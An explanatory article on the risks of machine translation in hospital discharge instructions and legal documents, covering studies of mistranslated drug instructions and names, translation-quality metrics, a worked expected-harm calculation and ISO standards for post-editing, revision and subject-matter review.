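# Human review of machine translation in medical and legal texts

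## Machine translation, its readers and its reviewers

Machine translation is translation by software, whether a dedicated system such as Google Translate or a general language model such as ChatGPT. The original is called the source text and the translation is called the target text. Hospitals use machine translation for discharge instructions and radiology reports. Courts, lawyers and public offices use it for witness letters, evidence and official notices. The people who act on these texts can often read only one of the two languages, so any check of the translation has to be done by someone else.

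### One instruction on its way to a patient

A doctor in a US emergency department gave a patient who was going home a written instruction to "hold the kidney medicine" until they had spoken to their kidney doctor. In hospital English, to "hold" a drug means to stop taking it for a while. For *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) ran this sentence and 646 others through Google Translate. Bilingual translators put the results back into English for clinicians to judge. The instruction had become "keep the medication" in Spanish and "keep taking" it in Chinese. The clinicians rated both errors as potentially life-threatening. Elaine Khoong explained in a news article by Linda Carroll that the patient's kidneys were already getting worse and the drug could damage them further.

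The team made these translations for the study, and no patient received them. In practice, a doctor who wrote "hold" would know what it meant but would be unable to read the Chinese. The doctor could write "stop taking" instead before pasting the text into the software, but after that, nobody who knew the intended meaning would be looking at words they could read. Whoever printed the page and handed it over would see only that it was in Chinese. The patient would read a well-formed sentence saying to keep taking the drug until they saw the specialist, and because doctors often give that advice, nothing would look wrong. The kidney doctor would probably discover the mistake at the appointment, and the patient would have kept taking the drug until then.

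The patient or a relative might notice a translation error sooner. Kurtzman, writing about the study for the University of California, San Francisco, reports that the team advised doctors to bring in an interpreter by phone or video. The interpreter relays the doctor's spoken instructions while the patient reads the translation, and the patient can point out anything that does not match. The team also advised doctors to give patients the English copy, so that an English-speaking relative can compare the two. The first safeguard requires an available interpreter and a patient willing to interrupt, and the second requires an available relative who reads English.

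Some translation mistakes start with errors in the source text. One doctor typed "low back stain" for "low back strain". A reader of English would easily understand what was meant, but the translations came back as a patch and a spot on the back. Khoong and colleagues counted these as inaccurate, even though the software had translated the words correctly, because the patient still gets the wrong information. Spelling and grammar errors were the only feature that their full analysis linked to inaccurate translation. In both languages, the odds of an inaccurate translation were 2.6 times as high for sentences with such errors.

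The kidney sentence is among the study's worst errors and is not typical. Google Translate rendered 594 of the 647 sentences accurately in Spanish and 522 in Chinese. The clinicians judged that 15 of the Spanish translations and 50 of the Chinese ones could cause significant harm. These rates are not a reliable measure of today's systems, since Google has had years to change its software. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier study, report that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each got at least 90 per cent of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese, but did less well in Russian. Even when there are fewer errors, the doctor and the patient are no better able to spot those that remain.

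### How the software arrives at a sentence

Dedicated translation systems now mostly rely on neural networks, which are very large sets of simple calculations with adjustable settings, called weights. *How neural machine translation works* (Pérez-Ortiz, Forcada and Sánchez-Martínez, 2022) explains that engineers set the weights by training the network. They feed it millions of source sentences with their translations, measure how far its output is from each example translation, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights to reduce the difference. They repeat this process many times.

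To translate a new sentence, the first part of the network (the encoder) turns each source word into a list of hundreds of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. The encoder then recalculates each word's numbers using the words around it, a step called attention. As a result, "season" gets different numbers in a sentence about television than in one about summer. In one worked example, "Summer is the hottest season of the whole year", the words "summer" and "season" each get a quarter of the weight in calculating the new numbers for "season".

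The second part, the decoder, writes the translation one word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every word in the target language's vocabulary, given the source sentence and the words it has already written. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compare this to a phone's predictive keyboard, except that the predictions also depend on a source text.

This could plausibly explain the kidney error, though nobody traced it inside the system. "Hold" usually means "keep" or "grip", and the surrounding words, "medicine", "until" and "doctor", fit "keep taking" about as well as "stop taking". A doctor can tell which is meant from hospital usage and the state of the patient's kidneys, but the sentence includes neither.

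A large language model also writes by predicting one word after another, but it is trained on language in general, and translation is only one of its uses. The user asks for a translation in ordinary words and can add instructions. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), the professional translators who rated the output repeatedly objected that the tools had translated drug names, which should stay in English so that patients can find the drugs at a US pharmacy. A hospital using a language model can at least ask it to leave those names in English.

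The corresponding worry is that a language model will add content. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) report in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* that when Seattle Children's Hospital chose between the two technologies, its informatics leaders strongly preferred a dedicated system because they feared hallucination, meaning fluent content with no basis in the source. The language services team also preferred the dedicated system, after a trial on two instructions per language. This is very weak evidence for a general ranking. By contrast, in the small test by Wu and colleagues, which used four instructions in each of three languages, raters found potentially harmful errors in Google Translate's output and none in ChatGPT-4's.

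The Seattle team also tried to improve the dedicated system by supplying it with the hospital's own professionally translated leaflets: 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Only the Vietnamese version improved. The vendor had not enabled this option for Somali.

Both technologies can produce a good sentence with the wrong meaning. Researchers distinguish fluency, whether the target text reads naturally, from adequacy, whether it preserves the meaning of the source. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) points out that a reader can largely judge fluency from the target text alone, but can judge adequacy only against the source. A fluent sentence may have dropped a clause, swapped a name or settled an ambiguity that the writer left open. A decoder that favours probable words will nearly always produce text that reads well, but it has no separate step for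 checking the finished sentence against the world.

The gap is widest in languages with little training material. *ELR-1000* (2025) is a collection of texts, including recipes, in endangered languages of India. Google's Gemini translated one cook's sentence about star fruit and fish curry as a dish of bamboo shoot and fish. In the hardest languages, Bodo and Kaman Mishmi, the models wrote entirely different recipes in readable English. Models do much better in widely used languages. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, most models preserved meaning competently in those languages. Yet the same models did little better than chance at judging whether a sentence was grammatical, and they tended to accept faulty ones. This is some reason to hesitate before using a model to check its own output.

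People are not naturally suspicious of smooth text. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which clumsy wording lowered readers' trust more than wrong meaning did, although wrong meaning is usually the bigger problem for someone about to act on the text.

### Why institutions use it anyway

Without machine translation, patients often get nothing in their own language. About 25 million people in the United States speak English less than "very well", according to the census estimate that Martos and colleagues cite. The US legal term for this is limited English proficiency. A hospital that orders a professional translation might get it in 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances, but more commonly waits several days, and by then the patient has gone home.

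Most US hospitals can reach an interpreter by phone, and many electronic record systems contain ready-made sheets in several languages for common diagnoses. These sheets don't cover instructions specific to one patient, such as coming to the eye clinic at eight on Thursday with records from another hospital. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) report in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* that acute departments frequently have no way to request a written translation of such instructions, so staff turn to Google Translate. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate in Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2025) begins by noting that most emergency departments still cannot get written instructions translated in time.

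How many patients go without? The figures vary a lot.

- At one hospital in New England, Austad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions*, compared 100 discharges of patients who preferred English with 100 of patients who preferred another language. Everyone in the English group got instructions in their own language. In the other group, eight did. Spanish speakers fared best, with four out of 20.
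- In *Unveiling the gaps*, a study of emergency department discharges, the share was 55 per cent, against 99 per cent for English speakers.
- According to *Translating Discharge Instructions for Limited English-proficient Families*, nearly half of hospitals do not translate discharge instructions.

So the 8 per cent from New England should not stand for the whole country. Even by the better figure, almost half of these patients get a page they may not be able to read. Khoong described one of them to Kurtzman, a man with a neck injury who had left the emergency department without understanding that he had to wear his cervical collar. He came back with the collar in one hand and the English instructions in the other and said, "I know these are important. Can you tell me what they say?"

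Khoong concludes from this that patients are worse off with no written translation, and she cautiously supports using the software. Taira and colleagues disagree. They would give the patient the English page, have an interpreter go through it aloud, and ask the patient to explain the instructions back. If that is really available, machine translation should be compared with an interpreted conversation rather than with no translation. Khoong answers in Carroll's article that discharge is hectic and that relying on patients to remember what they heard is "rather ambitious". Both seem partly right. An interpreter conveys the meaning better on the day, but the patient can reread a written translation later.

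A hospital writes for its patients, but in legal work the institution is often the reader, as when a lawyer or court has to read what a witness wrote in another language. Carpuat and colleagues describe a standard distinction between translating text to send to others, which requires high quality, and translating foreign text to get the gist, for which rougher output is enough. A witness's letter does not fit this distinction well, because the court reads it as an incoming document but may base a decision on a single phrase.

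### Translators, interpreters and the people who check

Translators work with written text, while interpreters work with speech in real time. The jobs require different skills, and a hospital with interpreters on call around the clock may still have nobody who can translate a page. Professional translators usually specialise in a field such as law or medicine, and they ask for a brief covering the text's purpose, who will read it and how much those readers know. A doctor who pastes a paragraph into a translation website supplies none of this information. Carpuat and colleagues quote an estimate that 99.97 per cent of the people who use machine translation are not professional translators.

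Human review takes several forms. In post-editing, a person corrects the machine's output while comparing it with the source text. In revision, a second person checks a finished translation against the source. In subject-matter review, the translation is checked by a doctor, lawyer or other expert in the content, who may not be a translator or read both languages. US health rules also define a reviewer called a qualified human translator, whose skill in both languages has been tested and who must be accurate and maintain confidentiality.

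Back-translation means translating the target text back into the source language, so that someone who reads only the source language can compare the two. It can introduce errors of its own. Khoong and colleagues had a second translator recheck every back-translation that seemed wrong, since otherwise they might have blamed Google for an error in the back-translation. Quality estimation is software that predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a trusted reference translation.

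Error severity is a judgement of how much damage an error could do. Martos and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that the error harms the patient, 2 that it impairs care and 3 that it delays care, and they called all three clinically impactful. A 4 means that the effect is unclear and a 5 that there is none. Professional translators scored the errors and referred uncertain cases to paediatricians. In one error that scored 1, an instruction to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, became an instruction about a test tube. A translation that warned of "changes in poetry" after surgery, instead of "changes in sensation", scored 2. Translating "lethargy" as "excessive sleeping" scored 4.

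A severity score leaves out how easy the error is to notice. Any patient can see that "changes in poetry" is nonsense and ask what it should have been, but a patient who reads "keep taking" has no reason to ask. The scores are also predictions, since neither the Seattle team nor Khoong and colleagues observed what patients did at home. For hospitals and courts, a consequential error is one that changes what a reader does or what an institution decides, with harmful results.

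The remaining questions about medical and legal translation are when an error becomes consequential and whether human review catches it. Review can improve a text considerably without catching its consequential errors. A reviewer might fix forty awkward phrases but miss the erroneous "keep taking", leaving the patient in as much danger as before.

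## Why ambiguity and wrong names cost more in medical and legal texts than in novels

Serious errors are easy to make and hard to notice when translating names and ambiguous phrases. Novels contain many of both, but translation errors in a novel rarely injure anyone.

### Ambiguous phrases

Abbreviations are the simplest case. Taira and Orue (2019), in *Language assistance for limited English proficiency patients in a public ED*, read the records of 253 patients who came to a Los Angeles emergency department over two days in July 2016. They report that doctors would type "Your US was normal", meaning the ultrasound scan, and that "US" would appear in the Spanish version as "Estados Unidos" (United States). Thirty-two patients received individually written instructions in Spanish, and the instructions for 24 of them had obvious errors. Most of the errors looked to Taira and Orue like machine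 translation.

Google moved to neural networks later that year, so the proportion is now mainly of historical interest. Current software would probably get the ultrasound sentence right, because "normal" fits a scan better than a country. Other abbreviations are harder to work out from context. In US hospitals, "MS" has stood for both morphine sulfate and magnesium sulfate, and a short note may not show which drug the doctor meant.

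A word written out in full can also have several senses, as "hold" did in the kidney instruction. When Taira and colleagues ran "Do not blow your nose" through Google Translate, the Chinese version used a character that more often describes the wind, and the Farsi version meant "Do not explode your nose." The Hindi word *bhai* can mean a brother or a male cousin, and a court that reads "brother" in one witness letter and "cousin" in another may think they contradict each other.

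A sentence can be ambiguous even when every word in it is clear. Claude Piron, who translated for the United Nations and the World Health Organization, cited an Australian doctor's mention of an epidemic in a "Japanese prisoners of war camp" during the Second World War. This could be an American camp that held Japanese prisoners or a Japanese camp that held Americans. A Spanish translator has to decide, because the adjective must agree with either the camp (*japonés*) or the prisoners (*japoneses*). Piron's solution was research, including a phone call to Australia. He estimated that about 90 per cent of an average text causes no such trouble, and that the other 10 per cent makes five pages take a whole day instead of an hour or two.

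Chinese writers often leave out the subject of a sentence, but English normally needs one. *Discourse Centric Evaluation of Machine Translation with a Densely Annotated Parallel Corpus* (2023) identifies these omissions as a significant source of errors when software translates Chinese into English without using the surrounding text. In a witness statement, such an error could name the wrong person as the attacker.

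Translating an ambiguous phrase does no new harm if the target language has an equally ambiguous one. The risk arises when the translation has to settle on one meaning. A human translator can then ask the writer or add a note, but software usually produces one reading without showing that there was another. A user could ask a language model to list the ambiguous phrases in a text, but few people will think to do this unless they already suspect a problem.

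### How names go wrong

Names usually have one right translation, but software can still get them wrong. Researchers call them named entities, a term that also covers dates and quantities. The most basic error is failing to recognize that a word is a name. *Discourse Centric Evaluation* includes a Chinese text about someone called Mu Zi, whose name the software translated as "Wood". The first character does mean wood, and Chinese has no capital letters to mark it as a name. Capitals don't reliably prevent the error either. Taira and Orue worked at Olive View Medical Center, which Spanish discharge notes often called "View Medical Center", with "Olive" elsewhere in the sentence.

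The same failure can be dangerous when it affects a drug name. Taira and colleagues tested an instruction telling a patient that their Coumadin level was too high and that they should take no more until a doctor had reviewed the results. Coumadin is a brand of warfarin, which slows blood clotting. In Google's Chinese translation, "Coumadin" became "soybean", both in the warning about the patient's level and in the instruction to take no more. A patient who followed the translation would stop eating soy and keep taking warfarin, risking serious bleeding. The instruction might not seem odd, because doctors do give people on warfarin advice about food. In Armenian, ibuprofen became "anti-tank missile", which is a worse translation but much safer, because nobody would act on it.

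Obscure names are harder for the software to translate than famous ones, and most of the people and villages in hospital notes and witness letters are obscure. *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), an entry in a competition on translating sentences that contain names, reports that a name's popularity affected how well English-to-Korean systems translated the name itself but made no significant difference to the rest of the sentence. This makes a reviewer's job harder, because a wrong name can appear in an otherwise good sentence.

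A language model may not use the right names even when it is given them. *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), another entry, looked up the names in each sentence and put them in the model's instructions, but the model did not always use them. The paper then added a step in which the same model checked the names in its own draft and revised it.

A name may have several acceptable spellings when it is written in another alphabet. The Russian name Юлия can become Yulia, Yuliya, Iuliia or Julia. Any of these is fine on its own, but if a birth certificate uses one and a witness letter uses another, an official may think they refer to two different women, or search a database under one spelling and miss the record under the other.

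Software can also drop a name or slightly alter it. *Towards English* (2026), a study of legal translation between English and Mizo, a language of north-east India, checked 842 mentions of names, case numbers and dates that should have passed through unchanged. The best way to read its results is one group at a time:

- The software copied 814 correctly, or 96.7 per cent.
- It dropped 13 altogether.
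- It changed the form of 15. "District Councils" became "District Council", which could point to a different body. The "Criminal Procedure Code, 1973" became the "Code of Criminal Procedure, 1973", which is the same statute under its official title.

A judgment may contain dozens of names. At a success rate of 96.7 per cent, a document with 30 such mentions would have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one mistake if errors fell at random. The real errors are not random, and some, like the retitled statute, would mislead nobody, but a lawyer would still need to check the names. The software also lost or paraphrased four of 208 abbreviations, including "P.W.1", the label that Indian courts use for the first prosecution witness.

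Readers can misread dates and doses even when the software copies every digit correctly. An American clinic writes 03/04 for 4 March, but a patient used to British dates reads it as 3 April. In English "1.500" means one and a half, while in German it means one thousand five hundred. The English word "once" is also the Spanish word for eleven, so a Spanish speaker can read a half-translated label that keeps "once" as an instruction to take eleven tablets a day.

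Name errors are a minority of translation errors, but they are more often serious than some more common kinds. Many researchers mark errors with MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), which records each error's type and severity. *REBEAL* (2026) looks at three MQM collections that give name errors their own category. Name errors made up between 2.6 and 14.7 per cent of the errors in the human reference translations. Annotators rated 19 per cent of the name errors as major in English-to-Russian translation, 38 per cent in Hebrew-to-English, and all 15 in English-to-Spanish. A set of English-to-German reference translations contained several thousand style errors, only one of them major.

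Human translators also get names wrong. In the English-to-Spanish collection, names accounted for 7.4 per cent of human errors and 1.4 per cent of machine errors. The humans did not necessarily get more names wrong, because name errors make up a larger share when a translator makes few other mistakes.

### The island with two names

In February 2025 the Japanese public broadcaster NHK ended an automatic subtitle service because it had used the Chinese name for a group of disputed islands. The islands are called Senkaku in Japan, which controls them, and Diaoyu in China, which claims them. According to a Yomiuri news report, reproduced as the AI Incident Database's *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025), an employee noticed the name in Chinese subtitles on NHK's English-language television channel, during a report on China's reaction to a summit between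 Japan and the United States. The subtitles read "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands".

NHK stopped the subtitles in every language the same day, 10 February, and announced the decision two days later. Its president, Nobuo Inaba, said that unstable translations made the service inappropriate for NHK and that the broadcaster urgently needed its own system. According to a Jiji report in the same database, *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025), the service first turned the English speech into English subtitles. Google's software then translated those into the other languages as the programme went out, so nobody could check the text before viewers saw it.

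The basic facts are secure, although the reports all rest on NHK's own announcement. They differ on whether there were nine languages or ten, but *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025), a Yahoo Japan report, resolves this by listing nine languages in ten versions. In the English text of that report, the error was in the English subtitles according to the headline, but in the Chinese ones according to the article. The report adds that NHK had labelled the subtitles as automatic and possibly incomplete, though NHK evidently still found the error unacceptable. It also says that a search of the preceding days had already found similar mistakes.

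"Diaoyu" is the ordinary name in mainland Chinese writing, so software that favours probable words would be likely to produce it, and a Chinese viewer would have found it natural. It was wrong because the speaker was Japan's public broadcaster, and the choice of name amounts to taking a side. A land registry, an embassy or a court dealing with a disputed town could have the same problem. The reviewer in such a case needs to know both languages and who is issuing the text.

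### Why similarity scores miss wrong names

Developers often compare translation systems by automatic scores. The best known is BLEU, which counts how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human reference translation. Its usual formula is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the translation that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four-word sequences. BP is a penalty for translations that are too short.

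In an invented example, a translated page of 20 sentences, each 20 words long, matches the reference exactly except for a one-word name in the middle of a sentence. The wrong name spoils one of the 400 single words, two of the 380 pairs, three of the 360 triples and four of the 340 four-word sequences, which lowers the BLEU score from 100 to 99.3.Using "physician" where the reference has "doctor" would lower it by the same amount. Two good translators never choose all the same words, so even good translations score far below 100, and a loss of 0.7 points is hard to tell apart from the effect of harmless differences. *Team ACK* explains that standard scores overlook names because names are too small a part of the sentence.

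COMET, a newer measure than BLEU, is worse at penalizing wrong names and numbers. It uses a neural network to compare a translation with a reference, and it generally agrees better with human judges. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) tested COMET by changing one thing at a time in a translation and measuring how far the score fell. The score fell much less for a changed name or number than for a changed ordinary noun. BLEU scores fell more for the name or number, probably because good translations tend to agree on names and vary in their other nouns. COMET's weakness remained when translations were compared with proper reference translations instead of other machine output.

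Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, describe the same trade-off and try to combine the two approaches. They gave the neural score extra information during training, including tags on individual words, and it became better at penalising critical errors. So a wrong name does lower a BLEU score, and developers can make neural scores more sensitive to it. But a document's average score is still a poor guide to whether a particular name is right.

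A more direct method is to check the names themselves. *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2024) introduced a score for this called M-ETA. People list the acceptable translations of each name, and M-ETA is the proportion of names for which a listed form appears in the translation. In the competition entry *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), three approaches had similar COMET scores, but Google's Gemini did better on names. The competition combined the two scores as a harmonic mean, 2 × COMET × M-ETA ÷ (COMET + M-ETA), so that fluent sentences could not make up for bad names. For example, invented scores of 0.9 for COMET and 0.3 for M-ETA give 0.45, while a simple average would give 0.6.

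M-ETA would catch "soybean" but miss a witness statement that swapped the attacker's and victim's names, because both names would still be present. It would also accept "Diaoyu" if the list included both names for the islands. Someone also has to write the list. A hospital could do this for its drugs, but a court could hardly list in advance everyone a witness might mention.

Cruder rules for finding name errors give many false alarms. *REBEAL* searched for source names that were missing from the translation. This rule selected 3,952 passages, but only 18 per cent of them fell in the annotators' category of name errors. Names often change correctly in translation, as when London becomes *Londres*.

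### Ambiguity and error in novels

In fiction, ambiguity may be deliberate. Henry James never settles whether the ghosts in *The Turn of the Screw* are real or the governess imagines them. A translation that made them plainly real would spoil the reader's experience of the book, but it would not change what the reader does afterward.

Translators also have more freedom with names in novels. The French *Harry Potter* books call Hogwarts "Poudlard", which is a good translation because it is funny in French. A translator who invented a new name for a drug or a defendant would be making an error.

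Translation errors matter in novels too. In the 1870s Lewis Mercier translated Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* into English and cut more than a fifth of it. Verne's narrator returns from the *mauvaises terres* of Nebraska, meaning the Badlands, but Mercier didn't recognize the name and translated this as "the disagreeable territory of Nebraska". English-speaking critics treated Verne as a writer for children for generations, and Verne scholars put much of the blame on translations like this one. That loss to Verne and his readers lasted far longer than the effects of most medication errors, but it came from the whole book rather than any single sentence, and no reader had to act on the mistake about Nebraska.

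Machine translation could also do this kind of diffuse harm. Moorkens, Way and Lankford (2024), in *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation*, note that its language tends to be less rich and varied than that of human translators. They quote a participant in earlier research who compared it to pre-cooked food that "always tastes the same". This would be a serious complaint about a novel, but a patient is better off if discharge instructions use the same plain word for the same tablet every time.

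Lawyers are sometimes vague on purpose, which is another objection to a sharp contrast with literature. In 1967 the United Nations Security Council called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The lack of "the" before "territories" left it unclear whether this meant all of them. The French text says *des territoires occupés*, which most readers would take to mean all of them. Diplomats and lawyers have argued over the difference between the two texts ever since. A translator of a treaty or contract therefore has to preserve deliberate ambiguity where possible, much as a translator of Henry James does.

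If a witness wrote something unclear in a letter, the translation should show that it is unclear, because the lack of clarity is part of the evidence and the court needs to know about it. But a doctor who wrote an instruction meant one thing, and the translator should find out what it was and say it clearly. A reviewer who applies the rule for one kind of text to the other will introduce errors.

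### A calculation of expected harm

The difference between a discharge sheet and a novel comes down to several quantities that multiply together:

expected harm = sentences × error rate × share missed by review × chance of being acted on × loss

The figures below are invented, only to illustrate the calculation. The error rate is the number of meaning-changing errors per sentence, and the novel's chance of action is for one reader.

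| | Discharge sheet | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 20 | 8,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors before review | 0.2 | 80 |
| Share missed by review | 20% | 20% |
| Errors after review | 0.04 | 16 |
| Chance of being acted on | 25% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Acted-on errors | 1 per 100 sheets | 1 per 6,250 readers |

The novel reaches its reader with 400 times as many errors as the discharge sheet, yet the sheet is about 60 times as likely to lead someone to act on one. Acting on an error in the sheet also does more harm. Someone who cooks a dish from a mistranslated passage in a novel might find that it tastes odd. For discharge instructions, Wu and colleagues list medication errors, failure to follow the treatment and unnecessary return visits as possible results.

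If an error that someone acts on costs $2,000 on average, again an invented figure, the expected harm per sheet is $20 with review and $100 without it. A hospital could therefore spend up to $80 a sheet on review before it cost more than it saved. Even very rare deaths or lasting injuries would raise the average loss steeply.

Multiplying the rates assumes that they are independent, which is probably too optimistic here because both reviewers and patients are more likely to spot nonsense than a plausible mistake. Suppose that half the errors are nonsense, such as "anti-tank missile", and that review catches 95 per cent of these and patients would act on 5 per cent of the rest. The other half are plausible, such as "keep taking", and review catches 65 per cent of these and patients would act on 45 per cent of the rest. The averages are still 80 per cent caught and a 25 per cent chance of action,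 but patients would now act on 1.6 errors per 100 sheets instead of one, nearly all of them plausible.

The harm a mistake can do also depends on how many people read it. A mistake in a note to one patient can harm that patient, while the same mistake in a leaflet that a hospital hands out for years can harm many. Reviewing the leaflet properly also costs less per copy, because the hospital pays for the review only once.

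### Deciding how much to automate

Few institutions could fill in all these figures, so several scholars have proposed simpler guides. The computer scientist Andy Way suggested in 2013 that the level of automation should match a text's value, risk and shelf-life. Moorkens and colleagues, including Way, restate the rule with examples. A social media message is soon forgotten and carries little risk, so machine translation is good enough. Patient instructions and lists of medicine ingredients are high-risk and need a lot of human oversight. A three-word advertising slogan is harmless but valuable enough to give to a human translator.

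The examples show that riskier texts should have less automation, although the rule's literal wording could mean the opposite. A more serious difficulty is that the three qualities can conflict. A discharge note may be useful for only a week, which would favour automation despite the risk. Moorkens and colleagues evidently give risk priority, which seems right for medical texts. A novel has low physical risk but high value and a long shelf-life, so under the rule it should also have a human translator.

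Carmen Canfora and Angelika Ottmann (2020) distinguish three levels of risk in neural machine translation: the damage that errors can do to clients and end users, especially where safety is at stake; legal liability for that damage; and data security, particularly when people paste text into free online services. The calculation above covers only the damage from errors. A lawyer who puts a client's confidential letter into a free website may do harm even if the translation is flawless, and reviewing it afterwards will not undo that harm.

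Lucas Nunes Vieira, who studies machine translation in public services, uses a graph with one axis for how heavily people rely on the software and another for how much is at stake. Directions around a hospital are low-stakes, even if the visitor depends entirely on the translation. Vieira is most worried about heavy reliance combined with high stakes, as when a health manager has software translate information leaflets and nobody checks the result. He considers consent forms a particularly bad case. Their wording seldom changes, a hospital can reuse them, and they have legal force, so there is little excuse for not paying a translator.

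Reliance is a useful addition to Way's rule because it depends on the situation as well as the text. The same discharge sheet is less dangerous for a patient whose daughter reads English. But Vieira does not think less reliance always makes a high-stakes text safe. Some social workers who doubted their interpreter used machine translation as a second opinion. He calls this precarious because the software is unlikely to be more reliable than a qualified professional.

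He also warns that an exchange can move from low to high stakes while people are still using the same tool. This can easily happen in writing. A clinic might reasonably use software to translate a reminder that gives only the time of an appointment. If a nurse then adds a line telling the patient which tablets to skip that morning, the reminder becomes a medical instruction and needs a different kind of check.

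## The forms of specialist review and what each can catch

A reviewer can find an error only if it shows in the text they are reading and they know enough to recognise it. A doctor who reads only the Spanish version of a discharge sheet cannot see that the software left out a sentence. A translator who compares it with the English will notice the omission, but may not notice an unsafe dose that appears in both versions.

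### Light and full post-editing

Many translation companies work to standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and outside auditors can certify that they do. ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017), the standard for post-editing machine translation, distinguishes two levels. Full post-editing should produce a text comparable to a human translation, while light post-editing should produce one that is "merely comprehensible". The standard's requirements apply only to full post-editing, and an annex gives guidance on light post-editing.

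For each sentence, the post-editor looks at the source and decides whether to keep the machine's wording, correct it or translate from scratch. Post-editors need the same kind of qualifications as translators. A project manager then confirms that the job meets the client's specifications, but may not read the target language. Nobody has to sign a statement that the translation is accurate.

Light and full post-editors both have to restore anything the software left out and remove anything it added. Their instructions differ more on terms and style. *Machine Translation Post-Editing Levels* (Nunziatini and Marg, 2020) compares four sets of guidelines, including ISO's. One set instructs light post-editors not to spend time researching terminology, and the others give them no instruction on it. None of the four mentions date formats or measurements for light post-editing, and only one does for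 full. A light post-editor could therefore follow the instructions exactly and still leave the American date 03/04 (4 March) for a patient who will read it as 3 April. This makes light post-editing a poor choice for medical texts, since it saves time partly by skipping research.

The word "light" also misleads clients. It describes the quality of the final text, but Nunziatini and Marg, who work for the translation company Welocalize, report that some people think it describes the amount of work, so that a language the software handles well needs only light post-editing. A Spanish discharge sheet has to be as exact as a Somali one, even if the Spanish post-editor has less to correct.

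Post-editing is well suited to catching errors that show up in a side-by-side comparison, such as a missing sentence, a changed name or a dropped "not". It is weaker on ambiguous phrases, because the post-editor sees the machine's interpretation before forming their own. The guidelines also call for post-editors to keep as much of the machine's wording as possible, which saves time but gives them another reason to accept a plausible reading.

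Software can do the post-editing too. In *Exploring ChatGPT's potential for augmenting post-editing in machine translation across multiple domains* (Algaraady and Mahyoob, 2025), two professional translators and ChatGPT-4o corrected Google's Arabic translations of about 6,200 words of English. Three other professionals rated the human versions higher on most measures, though ChatGPT was faster. In one medical sentence, Google had only spelled "astigmatism" in Arabic letters. The human post-editor replaced this with the Arabic term, but ChatGPT left it unchanged. ChatGPT also changed a correct "his health" to "their health". Newer models would probably do better, but any editor can introduce an error while correcting a text, and another reader is needed to find it.

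### Revision by a second translator

Under ISO 17100, the corresponding standard for human translation, translators check their own work before passing it to a reviser. ISO (2015) requires revisers to have either a translation degree, a degree in another subject plus two years' full-time experience of translating, or five years' experience without a degree. They also need experience in the field of the text, which is important for medicine and law. The reviser either corrects errors or recommends corrections to the translator. According to the passages quoted in Text United's *What is a revision in a translation project?*, the reviser must also tell the company what they corrected.

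A reviser is a good safeguard against mistakes caused by tiredness or carelessness. A translator who skipped a line will probably miss the omission when rereading, but a reviser probably won't. Revision is less effective when the reviser shares the translator's misunderstanding, which can happen if the source is ambiguous and the translation reads well.

ISO 17100 does not cover post-edited machine translation, and Nunziatini and Marg point out that ISO 18587 does not specify how many linguists should work on a text. Two people therefore check a human translation under ISO 17100, while only one may check a machine translation under ISO 18587. Many clients, especially in regulated fields such as the life sciences, contract and pay for a separate revision as well as post-editing. The boundary between the standards is also unclear, because a translator who accepts a machine's suggestion inside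 ordinary translation software is not post-editing by ISO's definition.

ISO is revising both standards. The German standards institute, DIN (2026), opened a draft of the new ISO 18587 for public comment until 11 November 2026. Its title refers to "non-human translation output", which covers language models as well as dedicated translation systems. The draft includes a clause on revision and a table of questions for deciding whether a text is suitable for machine translation. Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, says the new version gives more weight to risk assessment and the client's needs. For ISO 17100, the trade association ATC expects discussion of whether to keep the compulsory check by a second person and whether to keep excluding post-edited machine output. For now, a hospital that asks only for an "ISO-certified" translation may not get a reviser, so it should ask for one explicitly.

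### Subject-matter review

ISO 17100 includes an optional further step called review, in which a subject specialist reads only the target text and judges whether it suits its purpose. A hospital might ask a Spanish-speaking pharmacist to read a leaflet, or a law firm might send a translated contract to a lawyer in the other country. The specialist can confirm that the content makes sense, but not that it matches the source.

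A subject specialist can catch errors that the author made. People with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. If a doctor types "every day" by mistake, a post-editor and a reviser could both approve the Spanish *todos los días*, since it is an accurate translation, but a pharmacist would stop it. Lawyers can catch similar errors in legal terms, such as a phrase that names a procedure that does not exist in the country where the contract will apply.

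Omissions, changes from one ordinary dose to another, and swapped names in a witness statement usually leave no trace for this reviewer to find. Experts may also "correct" something the author meant. A cardiologist who reads an unusual instruction might replace it with the usual one, unaware that the patient has a kidney problem. So a translator should compare the expert's changes with the source before anyone uses the text.

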